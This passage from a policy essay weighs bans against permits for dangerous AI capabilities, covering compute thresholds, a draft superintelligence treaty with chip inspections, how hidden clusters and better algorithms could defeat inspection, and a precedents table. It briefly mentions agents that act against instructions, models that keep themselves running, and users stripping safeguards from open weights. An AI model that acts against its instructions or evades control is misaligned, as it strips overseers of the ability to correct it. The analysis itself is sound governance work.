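
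OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more chips. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

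A rule can also miss a model by taking effect too late. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released, and the last scores well above its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law that takes effect at release would not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, including the models it uses to automate AI research. Computing thresholds are still useful for deciding whom to inspect, but they are a poor way to decide which models are safe.

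### Can developers take a capability out?

If a company could remove the dangerous part of a model and keep the rest, lawmakers could ban that part alone. Suppose that a company removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data. The model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test, when it would otherwise have scored 90, and the company's previous model scored 30. Without the removal the new model would have gained 60 points, and with it the model still gains 50, so

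50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83,

or about five-sixths of the improvement, survives.

A result like this would be likely if hacking is mostly programming and patient reasoning, because a model that learns how software works also learns how it fails. A law that removed models' ability to attack computers would then have to ban models that are good at writing software, which is one of the main uses people pay for.

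Biology may be easier to separate out. A model cannot easily infer the result of an experiment missing from its training data, so removing papers on how to make particular germs more dangerous could leave a real gap. But a user could paste a missing paper into the conversation, and a model with strong general skills might then be able to use it well.

Anthropic restricts access to its model's knowledge instead of removing it. It offers one underlying model in two versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. This resembles a licence to buy a controlled chemical. The restriction works only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can strip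 out its safeguards, and anyone with enough chips can try to train a missing skill back in.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They concede that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but consider superintelligence an exception. Their draft begins with a promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anything that materially advances towards it. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology before it exists. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the protocol bans the use and transfer of such lasers but still allows countries to develop them.

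The United States and China would form an executive council and would each have a veto. Other countries could join the council later. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The treaty sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
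| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, techniques from an approved list, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ on a model that already existed | Banned |

The main limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would cover many of the efficient models Kaplan described. It would also have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep running models that existed when the treaty took effect.

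Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and place it in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check whether the chips in each centre were training new models or only running approved ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could take two to five years to develop.

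New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the memory they need. Under the treaty, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other but normally not to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join, as the trade rules on CFCs did.

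Limits on chips would stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train AI with fewer of them, so the draft treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative. The restriction would have to cover work on data as well as model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model design 3.7 times. The treaty's definition of restricted methods includes preparing data, which companies also do for many harmless purposes.

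A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually other members might disrupt its project by whatever means they had. The ban would end when the danger had passed. Signs of this suggested in the draft include years of success in solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Because it has conditions for ending, the ban is a moratorium, though one that might last decades, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill has no such conditions.

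Its drafters admit that governments do not want such a treaty now. They also admit that it would give up real benefits, expose commercial secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse.

### How chip inspection could fail

Small errors in the count could matter, as they do in a plutonium plant. If the world has ten million H100s or equivalent chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 are enough to train a frontier model. Even 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months at the speed the treaty's drafters assume. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips from its power use and buildings. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000,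 and they expect real difficulty below 100.

Better algorithms would shrink the target that inspectors have to find. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the need falls by a factor r each year, it drops to a lower level L after

ln(10²⁶ ÷ L) ÷ ln r

years. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, which gives the last column:

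| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁴, the treaty's limit | Time until 16 unmonitored chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

At the fastest rate, the treaty's inspectors would be looking for machines small enough to fit in a cupboard soon after it came into force. The research restrictions might slow this down. A hidden cluster could also gain less than the headline rate suggests because, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains, many improvements help less on small runs than on large ones.

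Kaplan's disclosure set off an argument about this within a day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for agreements that rely on counting chips, since unmonitored hardware might already be close to dangerous. One reply noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Another concluded that a pause could not last as long as planners had hoped. This last reading seems the soundest. A treaty could still stop the largest training runs, but its drafters have less time than they thought.

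Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four reversible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods that need far less computation, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can keep itself running.

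The last three are so serious because a frontier model takes far more chips to train than to run. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, so inspectors must then worry about every small cluster in the world. Deleting the model does not solve the problem, because training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of a leading open model, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary disk. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, whereas inspectors could watch chemical weapons being destroyed.

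This kind of ban therefore cannot control some capabilities of open-weight models. The treaty would cap retraining of existing models at 10²³ operations, but sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that many in about 73 days, and many useful modifications need far less computation. Governments could still stop developers from building a more dangerous successor.

Barnett recommends measures well short of a ban: governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring and make companies report what their models can do. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping an option open, applied to the power to regulate. It is persuasive where the measures have few drawbacks, but steering small buyers towards rented chips would give the largest cloud companies more power. Barnett also argues for acting early because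 nobody will recognise the point of no return, but that reason would apply equally well in any later year.

### The case for permits and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences, and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On this view, lawmakers should license and audit the technology, fix the weak points it exposes, and keep learning.

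Resilience works well against hacking and code-breaking. Better passwords and prompt software updates stop most attacks whether the attacker uses a commercial model, a downloaded one or no AI at all, and a new cipher protects against methods that nobody has disclosed. In biology, better ventilation, disease surveillance and fast vaccine production would limit natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones. Such defences reduce H, the size of the disaster in the algebra that compared bans with permits, which helps both under a permit and under a ban that somebody evades. Resilience can replace a ban only when it makes the remaining harm small enough to accept.

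Scher and colleagues doubt that it can, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to mount and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would win in the long run, attackers may strike before defences are ready. Slow organisations make this worse. A hospital, for example, needs a budget and a committee's approval to replace its software, while criminals can act without either. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that the companies running America's critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Funding for resilience has begun to arrive, including $25 billion committed by the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

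Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument about today's capabilities, which a ban on training can no longer remove. Their position is weakest on superintelligence, because it relies on human institutions setting a pace that leaves time to adapt. If AI research comes to run mostly without people, those institutions may no longer set the pace, and nobody can recover from a permanent loss of control.

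Competition between countries complicates both approaches. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains little by dropping its safety rules to win a race, because leads do not last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is a good argument for strict permits, but it also counts against a ban by one country alone. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

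### Which precedents fit

AI help with biological weapons fits the general-purpose criterion of the weapons treaties, which leaves biology legal but forbids its use for weapons. The EU's rule on undressing tools shows how to apply this criterion to a model's maker. A company would break the law if users could readily get help with biological weapons from its model and the company had failed to take up-to-date precautions. This approach no longer fits once the company publishes the model's weights, because the precautions then depend on whoever downloads them.

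For cyberattack, the nearest precedent is the chemical industry, which makes poisons for lawful customers under inspection. Inspectors can weigh the tonnes of material at a chemical plant, but they have nothing comparable to measure in a model skilled at cyberattack. Code-breaking resembles CFCs in that a good substitute exists, but the substitute replaces the encryption under attack rather than the dangerous product.

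Automated AI research most resembles gene splicing. Few laboratories can do such research, its hazards are uncertain, and a regulator could tighten or relax limits as evidence came in. But the biologists of 1974 had no products at stake and published their results, whereas Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found useful. Agents that ignore instructions are faulty products, and the safety standards for other products should apply to them. AI persuasion fits the narrow European ban on manipulation.

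Superintelligence has no good precedent. Like heritable genome editing in 1997, it has not yet been achieved, and like nuclear weapons, it requires scarce equipment that inspectors can count. But AI companies have a stake in building superintelligence, whereas hardly any company had a stake in editing embryos. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips needed, while knowing how to build a bomb never removed the need for fissile material.

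In the table, "yes" favours a ban, and a question mark means the evidence is mixed or people disagree. The two features that best matched past bans were harm inseparable from use and low value. No capability has a clear "yes" for the first, and only help with biological weapons and acting against instructions have one for the second.

| Capability | Irreversible harm | Harm inseparable from use | Low value or good substitutes | Clear definition | Detectable violations | Little existing investment | Moral revulsion |
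|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes: nobody can recall an epidemic | ? Some knowledge may be removable | Yes: almost no lawful use | ? Vaccine work raises similar questions | No: downloaded models leave no record | Yes: no legal market | Yes: long taboo |
| Cyberattack | ? Money can be repaid, deaths cannot be undone | No: testers use the same skills | No: defenders need it | No: permission decides | ? Victims notice, the model stays unknown | No: large security industry | No: familiar crime |
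| Code-breaking | ? Ciphers are replaceable, leaked secrets are not | No: finders can warn others | No: exposes weak ciphers | ? Shades into ordinary mathematics | No: an eavesdropper leaves no trace | ? Small field, costly models | No: little public feeling |
| Automated AI research | ? Depends on what it produces | No: limits on speed are possible | No: drives progress | ? Shades into help with coding | ? Visible mainly to the company | No: billions of dollars a quarter | No: mostly out of sight |
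| Acting against instructions | ? Depends on what the agent does | No: agents are useful without it | Yes: nobody wants it | ? May look like initiative | ? Outsiders rely on company reports | ? Agents are big business, the fault is not | ? Unease more than disgust |
| Mass persuasion | ? Minds change back, elections stand | No: depends on the message | No: charities and teachers use it | No: ordinary speech | No: conversations are private | No: advertising | ? Mainly when secret |
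| Superintelligence | Yes: if people lose control | ? Depends whether control is possible | ? Depends on the same question | No: wording may cover present models | ? Until training needs few chips | No: leading companies' goal | ? Fear more than disgust |
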